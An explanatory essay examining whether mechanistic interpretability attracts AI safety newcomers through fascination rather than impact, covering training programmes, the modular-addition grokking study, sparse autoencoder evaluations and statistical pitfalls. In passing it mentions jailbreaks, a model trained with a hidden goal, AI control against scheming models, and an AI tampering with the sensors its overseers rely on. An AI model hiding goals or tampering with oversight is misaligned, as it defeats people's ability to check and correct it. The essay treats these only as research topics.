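# The complaint that interpretability attracts AI safety newcomers through intellectual appeal rather than impact

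## What the complaint says

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people enter it through mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, and try to explain how they produce their answers. For several years, some interpretability researchers and outsiders have complained that newcomers (typically students, career changers or participants in training programmes) choose interpretability because it fascinates them, and that more important work is short of people as a result. Defenders reply that fascination is a good reason to choose a research area, or at least no worse than the other reasons a newcomer might have.

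### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A chatbot converts a prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming list a by a grid of numbers W, adds constants b, and applies a rule f, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The outgoing list is a′ = f(Wa + b). The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, also called parameters. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The lists a and a′ are activations, the intermediate results, which change with every prompt.

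Training software, rather than an engineer, chooses the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished network works, but nobody has written down how. Neel Nanda, then head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a September 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers can see the numerical value of every weight but do not know what any of them means.

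Interpretability researchers try to supply the meaning, largely by experiment. One of Nanda's examples is activation patching. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and saves the activations, then asks the same question about Babe Ruth while overwriting the activations in one part of the network with those saved from the Jordan run. If the answer flips from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge. Neuroscientists cannot rerun a brain under identical conditions with one piece changed.

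The most ambitious of these experiments aim at full reverse engineering, a complete account of the computation a network performs. The most modest use probes, simple classifiers that detect a single concept, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, classifies probing separately, as "top-down", because the researcher starts with a concept and looks for it in the network, whereas mechanistic work builds up from the network's components. Nanda still counts probes as interpretability but admits that some people won't. The boundary matters to the dispute because a good argument for probes gives little support to spending years on reverse engineering.

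### What else a newcomer could work on

Evaluation researchers test what a model can do, and what it tends to do, by setting it tasks and observing its behaviour from outside. Robustness researchers look for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get help the model should refuse), and try to fix the weaknesses they find. Oversight researchers study how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. Researchers in the related field of AI control assume that a model may be working against its operators, and look for monitoring and restrictions that would still keep it from doing damage. Technical governance researchers do the engineering that regulation depends on, such as developing methods for auditing a model.

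Another approach, theory, tries to settle questions about safe AI by mathematics and argument. The best-known group doing this work is probably the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the center's reputation for unusual abstraction and says that mechanistic interpretability "seemed more concrete and approachable" by comparison.

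More experienced people also like interpretability. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, lists mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations, and governance as the research directions that excited them most. Anyone who makes the complaint therefore has to explain why newcomers' enthusiasm is suspect when more experienced people shared it.

### How newcomers enter

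The usual routes into the field are short and informal compared with a doctorate. Some people begin with an introductory course or a hackathon, where small teams attempt a research project over a few days. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming skills, and anyone can work through its interpretability tutorials alone for free. AI Safety Camp puts strangers into remote teams for several months to try out a research proposal.

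The most prominent of the mentored fellowships is MATS. Applicants choose a mentor from a list and apply to that person. Those admitted work full time in Berkeley for a couple of months with weekly supervision. In practice, applicants choose a research area when they choose a mentor, often before having done any research in it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had supervised about 50 people, and that those he had met through this route ranged from undergraduates to professors and mid-career finance researchers. The news outlet Transformer reported in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was approaching Harvard's.

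Philanthropy pays for much of this. Transformer reports that a small, close-knit group of donors supports both MATS and ARENA. The donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025), is also Transformer's main funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than six times as much as the next funder on its list, and projects that it will give about $1 billion in 2026. Longterm Wiki reproduces the text of one grant to ARENA, for £845,790. Donors give this money to reduce risk, which is one reason a newcomer's choice of subject is not treated as a purely private matter.

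### Nerd sniping

The complaint's usual term, "nerd sniping", comes from the xkcd web comic *Nerd Sniping*, published on 12 December 2007. In it, Black Hat sits by a road and explains that a certain type of brain is easy to disable, because when it is shown an interesting problem "it involuntarily drops everything else to work on it". He then holds up a puzzle about electrical resistors in front of a physicist who is crossing the road. The physicist stops to think and is hit by traffic, according to explain xkcd's *356*. The puzzle also interested a real physicist, Dan MacIsaac, who shared the comic with colleagues in the March 2008 mailing-list thread *resistors & nerd sniping*, asked for hints towards an elegant solution and said he had none.

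The joke depends on the physicist being in the road. A physicist who puzzled over resistors at a desk on a free afternoon would just be enjoying physics. A problem nerd-snipes someone when it draws their attention away from something they had reason to do. People in AI safety often use the term more loosely, for anything technical and absorbing, and this can imply that interpretability pulled someone away from better work when the speaker has only shown that it is fascinating. That it is fascinating needs little defence, but whether it pulled someone away from better work depends on what they would otherwise have done.

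### From 2021 to 2025

Remmelt Ellen wrote in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) that an upsurge of interpretability teams joined AI Safety Camp in 2021, and that the subject "nerdsniped many". In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught newcomers at training camps, called interpretability a honeypot for junior researchers who would probably be better off doing something else, and cited participation figures in support. In September 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that mechanistic interpretability was "an enormous nerd snipe" and that people should expect it to attract too large a share of the available people.

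Ellen's account is a recollection, written four years later in a polemic against the founders of Anthropic, so it should be treated with some caution. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the camp's write-up of one 2021 edition, describes six teams, two of which worked on interpretability. The other four studied cooperation over shared resources, agents that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar settings, the balancing of conflicting objectives, and cautious learning. Two out of six is a large share for one subject, but hardly a rush into it. A commenter on a post that Ellen published in late 2022 made a similar complaint closer to the time, calling it unfortunate that "so many talented and well-meaning people" were sinking their time into an unpromising direction. The commenter didn't explain why they did so. The idea that fascination was the cause is a further claim, and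 it is more credible coming from Nanda, who helped to build the field and still recommends it to some people.

### The argument and its weak points

Set out in full, the complaint has three premises.

1. The appeal premise: newcomers choose interpretability largely because it is intellectually attractive.
2. The importance premise: one more newcomer reduces risk less in interpretability than in other open safety work.
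3. The diversion premise: many who enter interpretability would otherwise have done that more important work.

Critics conclude that interpretability's appeal hurts AI safety as a field, because the same people could have provided more protection by doing other work.

Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. If newcomers choose interpretability because the mentors, tutorials and jobs are there, they might still be in the wrong field, but not because of their taste for puzzles, and the people who fund and run the programmes would be the ones to fix it. If the importance premise is false, newcomers who follow their curiosity end up where they are needed. If the diversion premise is false, interpretability has taken nobody from oversight or governance, and has brought in people who would otherwise have gone into finance or ordinary software.

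Whether interpretability's appeal does net harm depends heavily on how many of the people it attracts would otherwise have done other safety work. Suppose a newcomer does an amount of good i in interpretability and would do a larger amount o in other safety work. Suppose also that a fraction d of entrants would otherwise have done that other work, and the rest would have done nothing for AI safety. For every hundred entrants, the field gets 100i with the attraction and 100 × d × o without it, so the attraction does net harm only when d is greater than i/o. For illustration, if other work is one and a half times as valuable, more than two thirds of entrants would have to be diverted; if it is twice as valuable, more than half. A critic who wishes interpretability were less appealing therefore needs a high rate of diversion, but one who wants some entrants to switch does not, because each person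 who switches adds o − i regardless of how the others came to the field.

The complaint can be right even if interpretability is useful. The importance premise is about marginal value, the good that one more person does, which can be low in an area whose total contribution is large. A hospital with forty surgeons and one anaesthetist should hire another anaesthetist, even though surgery is valuable. Nanda, for example, told 80,000 Hours that there was a high chance of interpretability being a "medium big deal" and that he wanted more talented people in it, but that someone with no strong preference should probably go to a more neglected area. Even Segerie, who found most of the proposed uses of interpretability unconvincing, thought that some researchers should stay in it.

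### The two replies

Defenders of the newcomers' choice first point out that research careers are long. Interest in the work keeps people going through failed experiments, and someone who takes up a more important subject out of duty may do it badly or give it up. This is an objection to the importance premise, specifically to comparing areas as if each person would be equally effective in any of them, rather than asking how much good a particular person would do in each. Nanda, for example, thinks he would be much less effective in another field, because quick feedback motivates him and he finds the problems of interpretability "very pretty". The reply works only if the gain from interest exceeds the loss from working in a more crowded area. The interest must also be particular to interpretability, since someone who would come to enjoy AI control just as much would lose nothing by working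 on that instead.

The other reply is that newcomers are poor judges of impact anyway. To choose by impact, they would need a theory of impact for each option, explaining how the research would reduce the risk from AI, and a way to compare the options. Experts disagree about these theories and revise their own. Nanda once thought ambitious reverse engineering was the most important aim, but no longer does. Trying to choose by impact can also use up the time meant for research. In a comment on Nanda's guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, one reader describes following links from one "you should do this instead" to the next, and says they got much less done and learned less than if they had simply tried something.

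All three premises could be true even if this second defence is right. It counts only against the advice that usually follows from them, that newcomers should think harder about impact before they choose. But a mentor or funder might rank research areas better than a newcomer can, and the area a newcomer enjoys most may not be valuable. The defence is also in some tension with the defence from interest. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people are also very bad at judging which area suits them. If so, a beginner's feeling of having found the right subject deserves some suspicion too. He advises beginners to try several areas and apply widely.

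## Elegant puzzles and visible progress

Interpretability attracts people because its problems are elegant and because people who work on them soon have something to show for it. These motives differ, since a person who loves puzzles may spend years on one without solving it, while a person who wants results will drop it within a month. The comparison to the physicist who stopped in the road fits only the puzzle lover. Someone who stays in interpretability because the experiments keep working would presumably stay in a duller field for the same reason.

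### A network that adds

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, but they aren't guaranteed to find an explanation a person could follow. They occasionally do, and one of the best-known examples is a small network that learned to add.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

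Nanda worked out the network's method by studying its weights. The network treats numbers as angles. Imagine the numbers from 0 to P − 1 spaced evenly round a circle, where P is the modulus. To add a and b, turn through the angle for a and then through the angle for b. The wrapping round takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

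cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of P.

With modulus 7 and k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and the number 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, and that is where the number 2 sits. The score for each answer is cos(2π(9 − c)/7):

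| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With modulus 113 the steps are much smaller, and the best wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. Changing k only changes which wrong answers come close. The network instead adds five waves of different frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere.

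The researchers tested this explanation by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut the network's error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

### What the result meant for safety

Nanda and colleagues wanted to understand sudden changes in what a model can do. Some worrying behaviours, such as exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the intended task, can appear abruptly as models grow, and measuring a model's internals might give some warning. The researchers therefore measured how well the network did at each stage of training using only the five waves, and how much worse it did without them. The trigonometric method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes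 through the data, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on those pairs jumped afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers.

That result is interesting for safety, but limited. The researchers could build their gauge only because they already knew which five waves the finished network used, and they said they could not predict when a jump would come. Their network had one layer and did one task, and explaining it took a lot of manual work. The task also left no room for deception, since anyone can check the network's answers by hand.

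In 2023 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper objected to toy problems of this kind. He argued that safety researchers need to find faults nobody has thought of, in systems that do things nobody knows how to program. Someone studying a network that adds already knows what addition is and can test familiar methods as hypotheses, but that advantage disappears with any problem hard enough to need a neural network. Casper also complained that none of the favourite tasks seemed especially relevant to safety, and that researchers rarely explained why they had picked them. He accepted the modular addition result, which he thought was unusually thorough, and wanted exploratory work to continue as a smaller share of research. His criticism fits the field in 2023 better than it fits later work. In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability researchers were taking on real tasks and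 beating other methods at some of them.

Researchers have nevertheless kept working on the puzzle of how networks learn modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to other mathematical operations and describes the wave method as elegant but specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts findings that networks trained with different settings learn different mechanisms for the same sum, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a diffusion model that does its sums with pictures of numbers. Diffusion models are the kind of network behind many image generators.

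Researchers took longer to work out how the network does multiplication. They had found a mix of every possible frequency, so the network seemed to use some messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had been looking for the wrong kind of wave, and the network turns multiplication into addition. The trick also works with modulus 7, where 5 is the remainder of 3⁵ and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, we can add the exponents to get 9. The remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ has the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves 6 when divided by 7.

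A mathematically minded person would understandably enjoy this. Researchers were still working on modular arithmetic in 2026, more than three years after the original solution, so the problem still appeals to them. That doesn't show that any of them gave up safety work for it, since many people study how networks learn without thinking about safety.

Elegant results can also mislead people about what is possible. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that finding this "unexpectedly beautiful algorithm" helped make him hope researchers could understand everything important in a model, an ambition he has since given up. Elegant examples are good for attracting people to the field, but they aren't representative, because the networks that people manage to explain completely are likely to be the ones with simple explanations.

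### Beauty as a research policy

Chris Olah, whose work on image models drew Nanda into the field and who was later his boss at Anthropic, openly defends beauty as a reason to do interpretability research. Under the heading "Beauty and Curiosity" in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) writes that the goal is safety but that there is also "something deeply beautiful hidden inside neural networks". He thinks this beauty would make the research worthwhile even if safety were less pressing, and he compares it to the beauty of biology, where a simple process such as evolution produces endless complexity.

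Olah plainly concedes the critics' point that interpretability researchers have motives besides safety, but he also argues that these motives serve safety. In a note to the passage, he says that interpretability is still at an early stage, without settled concepts, and that researchers in such a field do better by following their own tastes, "including aesthetics", than by reasoning backwards from safety goals. They need to understand the field better before they can plan how to reach those goals.

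The essay gives this argument some support. Olah says that researchers can easily fool themselves by starting with a plausible idea and searching a network for it. Suppose a researcher looks for the place where an image model recognises dogs' heads. A probe may succeed at a layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because together those predict a dog's head very well. The researcher would then report a dog-head detector in a layer that has none. Someone who works upwards from small parts is less likely to make this mistake. If a circuit (a group of connected parts that perform one function) is small enough, questions about its behaviour become questions of mathematics. Olah accepts that the answers cover very little of what the whole model does.

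So the taste for small, exact problems has a reason behind it, but that reason supports careful foundations more than beauty, since a researcher could be just as careful with an ugly problem. Olah's tastes might also prove unhelpful. He admits to an aesthetic reluctance to hand interpretability over to AI systems, which he likens to some mathematicians' dislike of the computer proof of the four colour theorem. He adds a safety reason, that people might not be able to trust one AI system to audit another, and says he would gladly accept automation if it turned out to be the best way forward. It is hard for others to tell how much each reason influences him, and it is probably not much easier for Olah himself.

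### Why people stay with easy problems

Researchers who are indifferent to beauty might also end up in interpretability. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers an explanation that would apply to them. He begins with the old joke about a drunk man who has lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight, because that's where the light is. Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are "streetlighting" in the same way, working where progress is easy to see instead of where the problem lies.

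Wentworth explains how this happens mainly through two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but such progress is hard to measure and Bob's results are easy to see.

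A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 people start on each of two problems, and that anyone who goes a whole period without a result leaves. In any period, each person has an 80% chance of a result on the easier problem and a 20% chance on the harder one. The easier problem has 80 people left after one period, 64 after two and 51 after three, while the harder one has 20, then 4, then about 1. These numbers don't depend on how important the problems are or on anyone's taste. A crowded field is therefore poor evidence that its members were drawn by its intellectual appeal.

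The outcome depends heavily on how many people try again after failing to get a result. If only half of them leave after each period, about 73 people remain on the easier problem after three periods and 22 on the harder one, a ratio of roughly 3 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. Funders who pay for a second attempt could therefore do a lot to keep people working on hard problems, even if no one's tastes change.

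The example in Wentworth's essay concerns debate, not interpretability, and he takes it for granted that most of the field is streetlighting, saying that arguing the case properly would take hundreds of pages. He also concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones, which is a large concession because tractability is a good reason to choose a problem. In the calculation, a person on the easier problem gets four times as many results per period, so a result on the harder problem would have to be worth more than four times as much to justify choosing it. Quick feedback also helps beginners, who make many mistakes and need to find out about them. Someone who spends two years on an intractable question may learn only that it was intractable. Alice's departure needn't be a loss either, if she can do some good in technical governance.

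Wentworth thinks that individuals also flinch away from hard problems, in addition to the selection among researchers. His third newcomer, Carol, is working on eliciting latent knowledge when she notices a deep problem, which is that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and they might never detect that anything had gone wrong. The usual method of trying something and fixing what breaks would then fail. Carol briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may say that she is making a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then tackle the hard version themselves. Wentworth thinks that most often she just doesn't ask whether the easier work helps, because her friends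 treat it as useful.

Plenty of researchers will recognise Carol, but it is hard to test whether other people are like her. Someone with good reasons for working on a simpler version of the problem would act and talk exactly as Carol does, and Wentworth holds that people who flinch can always find a justification. He admits that he is speculating about what researchers are thinking and that they will find it unfair.

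Wentworth's remedy also fits poorly with the usual complaint about nerd sniping, because he objects to the ease of the work rather than its intellectual appeal. He wants to recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist because, in his experience, they look at the hardest problems and see places to start.

### When the scores improved and the tools did not

The test for a streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to study rather than what matters, is whether their visible progress leads to something useful. In interpretability, an unusually clear case is sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features.

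They address a real difficulty. A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the few that remain. If all goes well, each feature stands for something a person can name. In the original design, training minimised

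‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second discourages the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers judged the result on two scores. Sparsity was the average number of active features, and lower was better. To measure fidelity, they replaced x with x̂ in the language model and checked how much worse its predictions became. The two goals conflict, since using more features makes it easier to rebuild x accurately. An improvement meant better fidelity with the same number of active features.

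Researchers at Google DeepMind made several such improvements in 2024. In April, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) fixed a flaw in the original design, where the second term of the formula made the autoencoder underestimate every feature. With a single feature f, a true value of 1 and λ = 1, the sum (1 − f)² + f is smallest when f is one half, so training produces half the correct value. The new version computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. It needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity. In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used a learned threshold for each feature and matched or beat the other leading designs at every level of sparsity tested.

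This was skilful engineering, and both teams also asked people to check that the features were still about as easy to interpret. But nobody knew how much a better score mattered. There is no list of the model's true concepts to compare the features with, and a slightly more accurate reconstruction of an activation might be no more useful.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind group, reported their work on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a nasty passage in capital letters. They expected the autoencoder to do well because a classifier that used a few meaningful features should ignore accidental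 patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information needed.

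*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers based on sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. The researchers made the tasks harder by cutting the amount of training data, unbalancing it, mislabelling some of it or changing the kind of text. The classifiers beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the datasets. One feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

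The same researchers also checked whether newer autoencoders were more useful than older ones. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, while fidelity scores kept improving. Performance on the classification tasks showed a slight upward trend, too small to distinguish from chance. This is the most direct evidence that, at least for classification, the visible progress improved only the fidelity scores.

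There are reasons not to read too much into this result. One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's informal account of the project, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in this comparison, because some concepts combine too many features for a short list to capture. Smith and colleagues had also become unsure whether a perfect one should win. They had found autoencoders helpful for debugging, too. An early version of their data had questions only among the harmless examples, so a classifier could rely on question marks, and an autoencoder feature revealed this. Fixing the problem also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison a little unfair. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda described a contest at Anthropic in which teams of researchers tried to discover a hidden goal that their colleagues had trained into a model.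 A team with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily. Autoencoders seem better for finding things nobody thought to look for than for detecting something already specified.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field was probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders and that future work should put much less effort into the two scores. Their team gave the technique lower priority and later changed its strategy more broadly. This is a fairly good example of streetlighting by some of the most experienced people in the field. A newcomer who joined them in 2024 would have had good reason to think the work was going well.

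However, interpretability researchers also discovered the mistake, less than a year after the first of the DeepMind improvements. Kantamneni and Engels did their work in the MATS training programme, under Nanda's supervision, so trainees helped to correct the experts. They had wanted autoencoders to win. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared when they tried harder to find a good alternative. For example, a version of the autoencoder method that combined information from a whole passage won 19.6% of the time, but the figure fell to 8.7% when they gave ordinary probes the same advantage. This feedback was also quick, and it was more informative than the fidelity scores because it measured performance on a task that someone might want done.

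### Explanations of nothing

A researcher who gets a low score at least knows that something is wrong. Interpretability poses a more awkward problem because its methods can produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain.

Casper's 2023 critique included an early version of this worry. He accused researchers of cherry-picking the clearest examples to support their arguments. Some well-known papers had used strikingly clear images to show what individual neurons respond to, but when he looked at neurons at random, the images were usually much murkier. A large network has so many neurons and connections that a patient person can always find a few that seem to have a neat explanation. Casper thought such explanations made good hypotheses, but he wanted researchers to test them on many cases and compare them with simpler methods.

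Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take the worry further. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond, because the standard analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. At the usual threshold, one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real effect, so a thousand comparisons would produce about fifty false discoveries.

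A neural network with random weights is the equivalent of a dead salmon, because it has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues took BERT, a well-known language model, replaced its weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. Even random weights preserve some information about the input words, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment. They also cite similar findings by other researchers, who had got seemingly meaningful features by running sparse autoencoders on random networks, and had found several incompatible explanations for the behaviour of a single small network.

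They argue that the deeper cause, beyond careless statistics, is that a network's activations often fit more than one explanation equally well, so more observation cannot show which is right. Statisticians call such a question non-identifiable. Large networks add to the problem because they often have several routes to the same answer, so a researcher can switch off one route, see no change in behaviour, and wrongly conclude that it played no part.

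This matters for Wentworth's account of who stays in a field, because a researcher who finds a false explanation has a result and is encouraged to carry on, just like one who finds a true explanation. If false explanations are easy to find, interpretability will keep people regardless of how much they have understood. The modular addition work is better supported than most, because Nanda and colleagues correctly predicted what would happen when they removed or replaced particular parts of the network.

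As a simple precaution, Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only results that go beyond what the random copy produces. When they tried this with probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably. They call this test a very low bar. A method can clear it and still leave a researcher with several explanations and no way to choose between them.

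## Whether appeal explains why newcomers choose interpretability

Newcomers have good reasons to enjoy interpretability, because its problems are beautiful and results come quickly. The appeal premise is the stronger claim that they choose the subject largely because it is intellectually attractive. Most of the evidence for this premise is head counts, which show how popular interpretability is but are much weaker evidence of why people choose it.

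### Segerie's figures

Segerie published the best-known counts in August 2023. He reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at that June's ARENA course were on interpretability. At Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, interpretability events drew 3.12 times as many participants as other events. Segerie also called interpretability a very powerful attractor at the three most recent ML4Good bootcamps at the time, where all the students had started out interested in it. The interpretability groups at MATS were among the most competitive, and he worried that people who failed to get in were losing motivation.

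These figures are good evidence that interpretability was very popular with newcomers in mid-2023. The ARENA figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because interpretability was the one obvious choice for participants who wanted to do a safety project with the skills they had just learned. ARENA lists the subjects of the six-week course as the fundamentals of neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) and training at scale. Apart from interpretability, these are mostly general machine learning. The list does not include evaluations, which ARENA taught in later years.

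The course's organiser made a related objection in a reply to Segerie, saying that the final projects were meant to teach engineering skills and give participants practice in working as a group. The organisers had not at first planned to push for safety topics. The organiser thought many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. It also suited people who wanted to improve their engineering while getting a feel for safety research. The organiser later joined Nanda's group at MATS and so was hardly neutral, but was well placed to know how the participants had spent their time. The organiser added that some participants left the course keener on interpretability and others less keen, while their views of technical safety work overall improved more consistently.

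The hackathon figure has a different weakness, because people could reasonably prefer interpretability for a hackathon and something else for a career. Someone with a laptop can get an interpretability result from a small language model before the event ends. Segerie's comparison group included a "thinkathon" and an event on safety benchmarks, where projects may be harder to finish in a weekend.

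Segerie's account of his own choice is more revealing than the counts because it includes a motive. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability without asking too many questions. He says he didn't think hard about impact, which supports part of the complaint. But the reason he gives for his choice is that the subject suited his skills, not that it fascinated him. He also says he steered too many people towards interpretability and was trying to correct this, so some newcomers may have been following their teachers' advice.

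### What later participants liked

ARENA now asks participants which part of the course they liked best. The answers from four recent cohorts are the nearest thing to an update of Segerie's figures.

| Cohort | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Fundamentals | Final project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, April–May 2025 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| ARENA, September–October 2025 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
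| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Altogether, 40 of the 110 participants chose interpretability, 28 chose reinforcement learning and 9 chose evaluations. These numbers don't show that interpretability has become less dominant since 2023, because enjoying a week of exercises is different from choosing a research area. Their advantage over Segerie's figures is that the participants had spent a week on each of the main subjects and could compare them.

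Interpretability is the favourite, but reinforcement learning comes fairly close, even though it is a general method with no special connection to safety and does not involve working out how a mysterious mind works. Perhaps the participants like demanding technical work. They also estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each week's material alone. The cohort averages were 2.4 to 3.5 weeks for interpretability, 2.7 to 3.3 for reinforcement learning, and 1.3 to 1.6 for evaluations. By these estimates, the course saved people the most time in the two most popular subjects.

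The quality of the teaching material may matter too. ARENA found that participants in its mid-2026 cohort often thought the evaluation exercises were less polished than the earlier ones and gave slower feedback. The low score for evaluations may therefore partly reflect the exercises, and researchers who design evaluations professionally may find the work much more absorbing.

The results also vary a lot between cohorts. Interpretability got 8 of 27 votes in autumn 2025 and 15 of 29 the following winter, although the structure of the course had hardly changed. All three guest speakers in the winter interpretability week came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but two of them, including Nanda, had also spoken to the autumn cohort. With groups this small, the jump could easily be due to chance.

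### Alien minds and good publicity

Nanda thinks fascination is a large part of the explanation. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described AI models as confusing alien brains that are reshaping the world, and said that a field promising to make sense of them offers a "really appealing romantic vision". He included himself among the people it had attracted. His experience as a mentor gives his opinion more weight than an outsider's guess, but the people he supervises applied to work on interpretability with him, so they are likely to be more enthusiastic about it than newcomers in general.

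The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether AI control or oversight could be just as exciting as interpretability. Nanda answered that most safety researchers are bad at marketing. He said control researchers could present their work as a contest of wits against a scheming AI that might be cleverer than they are, and he thought one of them had recently done this well. He describes promoting research as one of his hobbies and thinks several of his interpretability colleagues are also good at it.

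If control would attract as many people with better publicity, then newcomers choose interpretability partly because of how researchers present it, and the subject's intellectual appeal matters less than the complaint assumes. This matters in practice because control researchers can improve their publicity, even though they can't make their problems resemble the inside of an alien brain.

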